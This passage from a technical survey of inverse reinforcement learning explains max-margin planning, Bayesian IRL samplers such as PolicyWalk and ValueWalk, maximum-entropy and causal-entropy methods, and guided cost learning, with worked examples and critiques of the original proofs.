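The weights behind the chosen policies mostly look sensible. For the nice driver, they are negative for collisions and highest for the right lane. But the proof guarantees nothing about the weights, and some have no basis in the demonstration. The human demonstrating the middle-lane style spent no time in the left or right lane, yet the learned weights are −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The weights in each round separate the expert from the policies tried so far, so they depend on the order in which the loop tries policies. In the corridor, the final weights are 0 for the left room and 1 for the right, although the expert goes left twice as often.

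This makes the method awkward for anyone who wants the reward itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) adapted max-margin IRL to infer the rewards used to train two small language models. They had trained the models to avoid toxic text, so they could compare the recovered rewards with the original one. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. However, they also report that different rewards could account for the same behaviour, so high accuracy doesn't show that the recovered reward was the one used in training.

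In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) match the expert's features without learning a reward function. They use the same difference between the expert's features and the learner's, but adjust the policy a little at each step instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. Their program also learns the features, which Abbeel and Ng had to supply by hand. On ten simulated control tasks, it learned from one demonstration without seeing the expert's actions, and scored 16% higher on average than competing methods.

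### Maximum margin planning

A policy that matches the expert's feature totals is specific to one environment. A robot crossing new terrain needs different totals, since the new route may contain twice as much road and no forest. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) addressed this problem in *Maximum Margin Planning*. Their outdoor robots already had fast route planners, and engineers were setting the cost of each kind of terrain by hand. Ratliff and colleagues therefore went back to learning weights, using example routes on several maps with different starts and goals.

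Let f(y) be the features of route y, added up along its length. Let L_i(y) measure how far y departs from the demonstrated route y_i on map i, for example by counting the cells that y visits and the teacher did not. The method looks for weights that

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ζ_i

subject to w · f(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ w · f(y) + L_i(y) for every route y on map i

The demonstrated route must score slightly higher than a similar route and much higher than a very different one. Requiring this margin means that an all-zero reward is no longer a perfect fit. The number ζ_i is the amount by which the demonstration on map i falls short of the margin, and C is the weight of the penalty for falling short.

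A map has too many routes to list, but a planner can find the one that violates the constraint most. Training adds L_i to the rewards, which makes cells away from the teacher's route look better than they are, and then runs the planner. It raises the weights of features that appear more in the teacher's route than in the planner's, lowers the others, and repeats. Each round needs only an ordinary route search on each map.

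In one experiment, a single example route on a satellite image taught the planner to follow roads on a different part of the map. Another example taught it to stay hidden among trees. On laser data from a helicopter, Ratliff and colleagues compared the method with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. The classifier was right 70–85% of the time, but its routes were poor. Errors compounded again, since even at 85% accuracy only about one in five ten-move runs is free of mistakes. Labelling regions by hand as low, medium or high cost gave cost maps that looked correct, but the planned routes were significantly worse than those from maximum margin planning. A later version, described in *Learning to search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009), guided a vehicle over hundreds of kilometres of natural terrain.

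### When the demonstrator is imperfect

The method works well when some set of weights makes every demonstration clearly better than the alternatives on its map. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observed that often no such weights exist, either because people make mistakes or because the planner's map leaves out something that influenced them.

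Suppose distance is the only feature, at a cost of c per kilometre, and a driver misses an exit and covers 12 kilometres instead of 10. The constraint becomes −12c + ζ ≥ −10c + L, so ζ is at least L + 2c. This lower bound falls as c falls, and c cannot go below zero because the planner requires positive costs. Each missed exit in the data therefore pulls the learned cost per kilometre towards zero.

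An incomplete map causes a different error. Suppose a driver takes route A on nine days and route B on the tenth, because of roadworks that the map does not show. No weights can make each route clearly better than the other. If C is large, the total penalty is smallest when A gets its full margin and the tenth day's demonstration is violated. The resulting reward predicts A every time, even though the driver sometimes takes B. A mixture of policies can reproduce the nine-to-one split, but many mixtures may match the same features. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by choosing the matching distribution over routes with the highest entropy.

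On real roads, maximum margin planning was moderately less accurate than the maximum entropy method. When Ziebart and colleagues predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, maximum margin planning got at least 90% of the distance right on 46.6% of trips, compared with 53.0% for their maximum entropy method and 43.1% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) repeated the comparison with far more data. With a simple linear reward, the margin method predicted 42.4% of car routes exactly, slightly fewer than a hand-designed formula (42.7%), while the maximum entropy method predicted 45.2%. With a richer reward function, the gap between the two learning methods shrank to less than one percentage point.

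## 2007: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but Ng and Russell's algorithms return only one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed assigning a probability to each candidate instead. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions based on what seems plausible before any demonstration. The observer then uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of rewards that make the expert's actions likely and lower the probability of the others, producing an updated distribution called the posterior. Unlike Ng and Russell's exact method of 2000, this approach allows for mistakes by the expert.

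### How likely is an action?

To update the prior, the observer needs to know how likely the expert's action would be under each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. They then give better actions exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q∗(s, a, R)) / Σ_a′ exp(α Q∗(s, a′, R))

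Here Q∗(s, a, R) is the optimal Q-value under the reward R, and α is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. If α is 0, the expert chooses at random. As α grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. An expert who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational, after a formula in physics in which 1/α would be the temperature.

Under this model, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. With two actions and α = 2, the expert picks the worse one 45% of the time if the Q-values differ by 0.1, 12% of the time if they differ by 1, and 0.25% of the time if they differ by 3. (Ziebart and colleagues soon objected that choosing action by action distorts the probabilities of whole routes, a problem known as label bias.)

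The posterior multiplies the prior by the probability of every recorded action:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a_1 | s_1, R) × P(a_2 | s_2, R) × …

Suppose the expert chooses between two actions and the episode then ends. Under one candidate reward the actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, and under the other they have 0 and 1. Both candidates start with a probability of one half, and α is 2. Each choice of the first action multiplies the odds on the first candidate by e² ≈ 7.4, and each choice of the second divides them by the same factor. After three choices of the first action, the odds are e⁶ ≈ 403 to 1, a probability of about 0.998. If the expert instead picks the second action once in three choices, the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the probability is about 0.88. Ng and Russell's exact condition would rule out both candidates in that case, because neither makes all three choices optimal.

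Mistakes can be informative. A perfect expert in the two-state world showed only that B is at least as good as A, but the error rate of a Boltzmann-rational expert also indicates how much better B is, provided the observer knows α. The action probabilities depend only on the product of α and the Q-values, so doubling every reward and halving α leaves them unchanged. Adding the same constant to both rewards also leaves them unchanged, so the observer can judge whether either state has a positive reward only from the prior.

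### What to believe before the first demonstration

Ramachandran and Amir describe five kinds of prior:

| Prior | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any reward between −R_max and R_max is equally likely |
| Gaussian | Most rewards are near zero and large ones are very rare |
| Laplacian | Most rewards are near zero, but a few may be large |
| Beta | Each reward is probably near the top or the bottom of its range |
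| Ising | The rewards of neighbouring states are related |

The first four priors treat each state separately. The Gaussian and Laplacian priors both favour small rewards. The Laplacian makes a reward of 2 in one state as probable as a reward of 1 in each of two states, while the Gaussian makes the second arrangement more probable.

The Beta prior is meant for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and most states do not. The version in the paper is symmetric, though, so it expects as many high rewards as low ones. The Ising prior comes from a model of magnetism and has the form

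P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. The number J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other (in this form, a negative J makes them tend to agree), and H shifts all rewards up or down.

Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's linear program from 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. The logarithm of the Laplacian density falls in proportion to |R(s)|, which matches the linear program's penalty, λ Σ|R(s)|. They omit the proof, and the rest of the correspondence looks looser. The linear program's score keeps growing as the gap between the best and second-best actions widens, but the logarithm of the action probability levels off once that probability is close to 1.

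### Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

A machine that has to act can follow only one policy, and it would be laborious to evaluate every policy under every candidate reward. Fortunately, it is enough to know the average reward of each state. As in Ng and Russell's derivation, the values V^π(R) of a fixed policy π are the matrix (I − γP_π)^−1 times the rewards. The matrix does not depend on the reward, so averaging over the posterior gives

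E[V^π(R)] = (I − γP_π)^−1 E[R] = V^π(E[R])

The average value of a policy is therefore its value under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest average value in every state. It also minimises the expected shortfall from the best achievable value, because that value does not depend on which policy the machine follows.

Ramachandran and Amir claim this for every p-norm of the shortfalls across states. The argument works for the sum of the shortfalls (p = 1) but not in general, because the other norms depend on whether large shortfalls in different states occur under the same candidate reward. A good average also doesn't rule out a very bad result under an unlikely candidate.

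### The PolicyWalk sampler

Computing the mean exactly would require integrating over every possible reward function, which is rarely feasible. Ramachandran and Amir instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possibilities and spend more time on the probable ones. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions with spacing δ:

1. Start at a random reward function R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
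2. Pick a neighbouring reward function R′ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R′. This is cheap because they are linear in the rewards.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the action π chooses, π is no longer optimal. Update it, starting from π, until it is optimal for R′.
5. Move to R′ if its posterior probability is at least that of R. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and stay at R if the move fails.
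6. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the reward functions visited.

If a neighbour is half as probable as the current reward, the sampler accepts it half the time. The sampler uses only ratios of probabilities, so it never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. Keeping the old policy saves computation because a small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy slightly or not at all.

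### The denominator that does not cancel

Another denominator, the sum in the action probability, does not cancel so easily because it contains the candidate reward's Q-values and therefore depends on that reward. Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as proportional to P(R) exp(α Σ Q∗(s_i, a_i, R)), as if this sum were a constant, and their proof of fast convergence uses the same expression.

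In the example with two candidates, dropping the denominator does no harm because it is e² + 1 for both. But suppose there is a third candidate under which both actions have a Q-value of 2, and all three candidates are equally likely at first. An expert with that reward would be indifferent between the actions, and would choose the first one three times in a row with probability 1/8. After three choices of the first action, the correct posterior gives about 0.84 to the first candidate and 0.15 to the third. Without the denominator, the third gets 0.998 because its Q-values are larger. For the same reason, a sampler that omits the denominator drifts towards high rewards everywhere, even though adding a constant to every reward has no effect on behaviour.

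Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the unnormalised exponential ad hoc and "probably the weakest point" of the approach. They normalised it and put a prior on α, so that the observer could infer the expert's reliability instead of assuming it. On random MDPs and mazes, the policies from their sampler outperformed the imperfect demonstrator. PolicyWalk improved only slightly on the reward it started from, which they attributed to its restrictive prior.

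When there are only a few possible actions, the denominator is a short sum, and later methods mostly include it. It is harder to compute when the demonstration is a whole movement of a robot arm, because the sum becomes an integral over every movement the person could have made. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) give the example of a robot learning whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. If the robot ignores the denominator and assumes a nearly perfect teacher, it always learns to hold the cup vertically, even when the teacher wants it held horizontally. They instead use Double Metropolis-Hastings, which simulates a demonstration for each proposed reward so that the unknown integrals cancel. In simulations and user studies, this method recovered people's rewards more accurately than the approximations then in use.

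### How fast does the sampler converge?

PolicyWalk also has to visit enough of the grid in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and N states, it comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε). The theorem requires R_max to be of order 1/N. This is because the underlying bound contains a factor e^{2β}, where

β = 2αN R_max / (1 − γ)

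With only ten states, α = 2, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, β is 400 and the factor is e^800. β stays constant as the number of states N grows if R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Ramachandran and Amir write that this is "not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But if α stays fixed, shrinking the rewards changes the likelihood. With 1,000 states and R_max = 1/1,000, all Q-values lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The best action is then at most e^0.04 ≈ 1.04 times as likely as the worst, so the model treats the expert as choosing almost at random. Multiplying α by 1,000 would offset the smaller rewards, but it would also make β 1,000 times larger. The theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence only when each observed action carries very little information. The sampler may also converge quickly in other cases,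 but the proof does not cover them.

### Random worlds and dungeons

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of imperfect expert. One had learned by trial and error but stopped before its policy was optimal. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly too small. Although PolicyWalk used a uniform prior instead of the true reward distribution, it came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value under those rewards. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older algorithm because it looks for rewards that are zero in most states, and the true rewards were nonzero in most states.

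They also checked the posterior itself for an MDP with 16 states. They generated many random rewards, kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and plotted their values for two of the states. PolicyWalk's samples had a very similar distribution.

The last test used adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the agent has a key or a door is locked. States that differ in a single fact often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The Ising prior, which can represent this similarity, gave significantly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors. A good prior made up for some of the information missing from the demonstrations, but choosing it required knowledge of the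 game.

### Looking for the most probable reward

PolicyWalk's sampling is slow because it must keep finding optimal policies as the reward changes. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They proved that optimal Q-values are differentiable with respect to the rewards almost everywhere, so a program can search by gradient ascent on the posterior. Storing each computed policy, along with the range of rewards for which it is optimal, made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

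Choi and Kim also argued that the mean is a poor summary because it averages over rewards that contradict the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a chain with rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The best policy always tries to move right, and the demonstrations show it doing so in every state. The optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the other action in the leftmost state, even though the priors were centred on the true rewards. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy. The example is consistent with the theorem about mean rewards, because the theorem concerns the average over all rewards the observer considers possible, while Choi and Kim judge the result by one true reward.

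Their experiments support MAP, but less consistently than they suggest. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 unknown weights and the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policy lost 0.16 in value, compared with 2.21 for the posterior-mean policy. On a 32 × 32 grid with 64 weights and a uniform prior, however, the MAP policy lost 1.63 and the posterior-mean policy 0.35. In a simulated car race, a fast expert took an average of 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy 25 and the posterior-mean policy 33.

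Choi and Kim also showed that several earlier methods amount to MAP estimation with different priors and likelihoods. For example, maximum margin planning without its loss term corresponds to a Gaussian prior. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses MAP estimation to infer the preferences of computer attackers. But MAP estimation produces a single reward, so it loses the attraction of the Bayesian approach, which was to show how uncertain the observer should be.

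### More than one goal

Demonstrations may also come from people who want different things. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave each expert or task its own reward and used a shared prior to express how closely the rewards were related. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided a single demonstration into parts, each explained by a subgoal with a positive reward in one state. The number of subgoals is not fixed in advance. Their method only considers states the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, so it can solve one planning problem for each such state before sampling begins, which saves a lot of computation when the world is large and the demonstration is short.

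*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) handles recordings pooled from an unknown number of types of expert, and runs the sampling in parallel to make it practical. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends Bayesian inference to groups, estimating each agent's intrinsic reward and how altruistic it is toward the others.

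### Replacing sampling with optimisation

None of this helps much when a neural network has to estimate the Q-values, because training one can take hours and a sampler would have to do it thousands of times. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) instead uses variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution until it is close to the posterior. Its method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other estimates Q-values. A term in the training objective keeps the two consistent, so AVRIL needs no separate planning step.

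They applied AVRIL to hospital records, since trying out policies on patients would be unethical. It learned when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator or gave them antibiotics, and it predicted these decisions more accurately than the competing methods. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense, though there was no true reward to compare it with.

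AVRIL trades accurate uncertainty estimates for speed. It keeps a distribution over rewards but only one estimate of the Q-values, and tying the rewards to that estimate makes their distribution much too narrow.

### ValueWalk: start from the Q-values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid repeated planning and still sample from the full posterior. Finding the optimal Q-values for a given reward means solving the Bellman equations, but going the other way takes one step:

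R(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′)

In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values were 8.1 for staying in A, 9 for leaving A, 10 for staying in B and 9.1 for leaving B. The reward for staying is therefore 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 in A and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 in B, as expected.

Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values instead of rewards. It uses them to compute the probability of the expert's actions, converts them to rewards to evaluate the prior, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. The calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use the slope of the posterior to make long jumps to other probable points. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that used the same kind of jumps. The table gives the seconds needed for one effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent draw from the posterior:

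| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with long jumps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk agreed on the smallest grid, so the gain in speed did not come from a cruder answer. The expert always headed for a goal cell with a true reward of 10, where the episode ended. In some samples from that grid, the goal had a mildly negative reward, but only when other cells had negative rewards too. The demonstrations could not fully distinguish a rewarding goal from a way to escape negative rewards elsewhere, and a single reward estimate would have hidden this ambiguity.

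On three simulated control tasks, ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but it needed 2 to 19 hours of computing, while AVRIL needed 1 to 5 minutes.

### Bayesian inference from Atari screens

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas. Its method, QVIRL, uses variational inference as AVRIL does, but fits a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it. The distribution includes correlations between Q-values, because those along a path depend on one another. The maximum in the Bellman equation has no exact formula for such a distribution, so QVIRL approximates it by comparing two actions at a time.

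They tested it on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 89% of the time, QVIRL's 90% and AVRIL's 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, the policies for the mean reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues also tried cautious policies, which maximise the average result over the worst 10% of candidate rewards. With QVIRL, the cautious policies raised that worst-case average only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the score on the true reward from 71 to 67. This suggests that QVIRL estimates the middle of the posterior better than its extremes.

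A well-calibrated posterior can also guide data collection by identifying the starting state from which an expert demonstration would be most informative. On the grids, QVIRL chose these states nearly as well as ValueWalk, whereas AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requested demonstrations. In a lunar landing simulation, choosing starting states this way worked much better than choosing them at random.

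QVIRL was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw screen images. Other researchers had already applied Bayesian inference to Atari, but they used rankings of recorded play, which avoids the planning problem in a different way. With 20 demonstrations of each game, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. Behavioural cloning scored 19.1 and 597, and IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. The demonstrations came from a trained program that chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, so QVIRL's assumption about the expert was guaranteed to be correct. Human players may make other kinds of mistakes, such as repeating a bad habit no matter how much it hurts their score.

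## 2008–2018: maximum entropy methods and neural-network rewards from demonstrations

A learner that matches an expert's feature counts gets as much reward as the expert, but many distributions over paths have the same feature counts. Suppose three routes to work are 10, 12 and 14 kilometres long, and a driver's trips average 11 kilometres. Taking the two shorter routes equally often gives that average. Taking the shortest route on three days out of four and the longest on the fourth gives it too, although the average gives no evidence that the driver avoids the middle route.

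Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where P(ζ) is the probability of path ζ. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference among paths beyond what the feature counts require. In the example, the three routes get probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

### Where the reward comes from

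Let f_ζ be the feature counts of path ζ and f̃ their average over the recordings. Maximising the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ is a standard problem with one Lagrange multiplier θ_i for each feature. At the maximum, log P(ζ) equals θ · f_ζ plus a constant, so

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ′ exp(θ · f_ζ′)

The exponent is a weighted sum of features, so the multipliers serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. In the example, the weight on distance is −0.42 per kilometre, so each extra 2 kilometres divides a route's probability by about 2.3. A path with a missed exit is therefore unlikely but still possible. For the driver who takes route A on nine days and route B on the tenth because of roadworks, giving each route its own feature yields a reward difference of log 9 ≈ 2.2, which reproduces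 the nine-to-one split.

The same weights maximise the probability of the recorded paths. In a world without random transitions, the average log-probability of the recordings is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f_ζ exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ), which is the average feature count under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ

or the expert's counts minus the expected counts. With a weight of zero, the three routes are equally likely and average 12 kilometres. The gradient is 11 − 12 = −1, so the program makes the weight negative and keeps adjusting it until the model's average is also 11. This search has no false peaks, and at the top the features match, which gives the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's method.

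### Two passes instead of a list of paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so a program can't list them all to compute the expected counts. Ziebart and colleagues instead used two passes over the states:

1. The backward pass starts with Z = 1 where a path can end. For each action, it multiplies exp(reward of the current state) by the average Z of the next state. The Z of a state is the sum over its actions.
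2. Dividing the Z of an action by the Z of its state gives the probability of that action.
3. The forward pass starts with probability 1 in the initial state and uses the action probabilities to compute how likely the agent is to be in each state at each later step.
4. Adding these probabilities over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying the visits by the state's features gives the expected feature counts.

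Their example of three paths from A to B shows how this works. From A, one road leads directly to B (path 3), and the other leads to a junction where it splits into paths 1 and 2. All three paths have the same reward, which we can set to zero. The backward pass gives Z = 1 at B, Z = 2 at the junction and Z = 2 + 1 = 3 at A. A driver therefore heads for the junction with probability 2/3 and picks each branch there with probability 1/2, so each path has probability 1/3.

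### Label bias

The Boltzmann-rational model from the previous section gives a different answer. At A, both roads have the same optimal Q-value, so the driver picks each half the time. Path 3 gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The model splits probability separately at each junction, so a path with few junctions gets more probability than an equally good path with many. This is the label bias that Ziebart and colleagues objected to in Bayesian IRL.

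The action-by-action model can even make the worst path the most likely. If path 3 has a reward of −0.5 and the others still have 0, it gives path 3 a probability of 38% and the others 31% each. The maximum entropy model gives 23% to path 3 and 38% to each of the others.

The bias also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a driver is indifferent and takes each path a third of the time. An observer using the action-by-action model with α = 1 would infer that path 3 is worse than the others by log 2 ≈ 0.69. More data would only make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

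The objection assumes that people choose between whole routes. A driver who chose by coin flip at each junction would produce the 50–25–25 split. The maximum entropy model also depends on how the map divides roads into routes, since splitting path 3 into two nearly identical routes would raise their combined share from a third to a half. Which model better describes real drivers is therefore an empirical question.

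### Pittsburgh's taxis

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They modeled the road network with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. After discarding about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Given a trip's start and destination, each program had to predict the route. The 22 features included miles on each type of road and the numbers of left and right turns.

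| Method | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The advantage over the action model is statistically significant but modest, about 190 more trips in the middle column. The difference is larger in the last column, where a typical real route was almost three times as probable under the maximum entropy model. This matters for applications that need probabilities, such as warning a driver about an accident on a road they will probably take.

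The model can also guess where a driver is going. For a driver who started at A and has reached B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where Z(B to destination) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from B. If the trip so far has been a sensible way to reach a destination, the ratio is high. Driving west makes an eastern destination unlikely because the remaining paths have become longer.

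### When actions have random results

Each road on a map leads to a known place, but a robot's actions can have random results. To handle random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the probability of each path by its transition probabilities, assuming that randomness had little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong with an example in which an agent can take a long, safe path to its goal or a shortcut that fails half the time.

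Suppose the safe path has a total reward of −2, a successful shortcut −1 and a failed one −100. The three outcomes get weights of exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, ½ exp(−1) ≈ 0.184 and ½ exp(−100) ≈ 0. The model predicts a successful shortcut 58% of the time and almost no failures. No agent could achieve this, because the model treats the shortcut's outcome as something the agent can choose for a small penalty. An observer who used this model to interpret a cautious expert would infer the wrong reward.

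Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. Maximising it while matching the expert's features leads to a "soft" version of the Bellman equations:

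Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum in the equations for an optimal policy, and nothing else changes. The two are almost equal when one action is much better than the others, but the soft value is higher when several are equally good. In the three-path example, the junction has a soft value of log 2, so a driver at A heads for it twice as often as for path 3, and each path again has probability one third. In the shortcut example, with γ = 1, the risky action has a Q-value of about −50, and the model almost never chooses it.

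To learn the reward, a program solves these equations for the current weights, compares the resulting feature counts with the expert's, adjusts the weights and repeats. This also works for a reward function that is not a weighted sum, such as a neural network, if the program uses the gradient of the reward in place of the features. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification, based on matching features, then no longer applies, although the method seems to work well in practice.

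### Gaussian processes

A weighted sum cannot express every preference that depends on a combination of features. Suppose speeding is good on an empty road but bad near a police car. A single weight on speed has the same sign in both cases. The designer can add a feature for "fast and near police", but only after realising that the combination matters.

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, let the program find such combinations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over the possible ways that the reward could depend on the features. It favours functions that give similar rewards to similar states, where the similarity of two states with features x and x′ is

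k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ_i λ_i (x_i − x′_i)²)

The number β sets how much the reward varies overall. If λ_i is near zero, feature i hardly affects the similarity, so the program can learn to ignore it. Training looks for rewards and values of β and λ_i that are likely under the Gaussian process and make the expert's actions likely under the soft Bellman equations. The Gaussian process favours simple reward functions.

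Their main test was a grid with coloured objects, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Within three cells of one colour, the reward was positive if the agent was also within two cells of another colour and negative otherwise. With 16 or more demonstrations on a 32 × 32 grid, the learned reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and it also worked on new grids. Linear maximum entropy IRL did worse, especially when the features were distances.

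Levine and colleagues also taught the program to drive as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic near the police. With yes-or-no features, it was only slightly better than earlier methods on the training highway, but much better on new highways. The earlier methods had found rewards that produced reasonable driving on the training highway for the wrong reasons. Results from human demonstrations were similar. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and expected little difference between methods when a designer already has the right features.

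Their program could combine features, but a person still had to supply them. It also needed the transition probabilities, because it solved the soft Bellman equations throughout training. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, but their method still required a finite set of states and known transition probabilities.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed both requirements. Their neural network computed a cost c(τ), the negative of the reward, for each trajectory τ directly from the robot's state, without features designed for the task. Z was now an integral over trajectories, and the backward pass can't compute it without a model of how the robot and the objects around it will move.

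They estimated it by importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate a quantity that depends on another. If a controller produces M trajectories τ_j with probability density q(τ_j), then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

Dividing by q corrects for the controller's habits, so trajectories that it produces often do not count too much. The estimate is poor if the controller rarely produces the low-cost trajectories that contribute most to Z. The best controller for this purpose produces trajectories in proportion to exp(−c), but nobody knows c in advance. The method therefore improves the cost and the controller together:

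1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Use the pool to estimate Z, and adjust the network to make the demonstrations more probable.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new cost, while keeping its behaviour varied.
4. Return to step 1.

The method is fast enough for a physical robot because no round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. When the program estimates Z from small batches of trajectories, it must include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise, the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without the penalty of a higher estimate of Z.

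Guided cost learning outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks, and a PR2 robot used it to learn from human demonstrations how to place a dish gently in a rack. But a neural network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so the method needed two penalties to constrain the cost function, one of them specific to tasks such as robotic manipulation. For tasks too complex for a few demonstrations to determine a good general cost, Finn and colleagues recommended keeping the trained controller instead of optimising the learned cost again.

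### Imitation with a classifier

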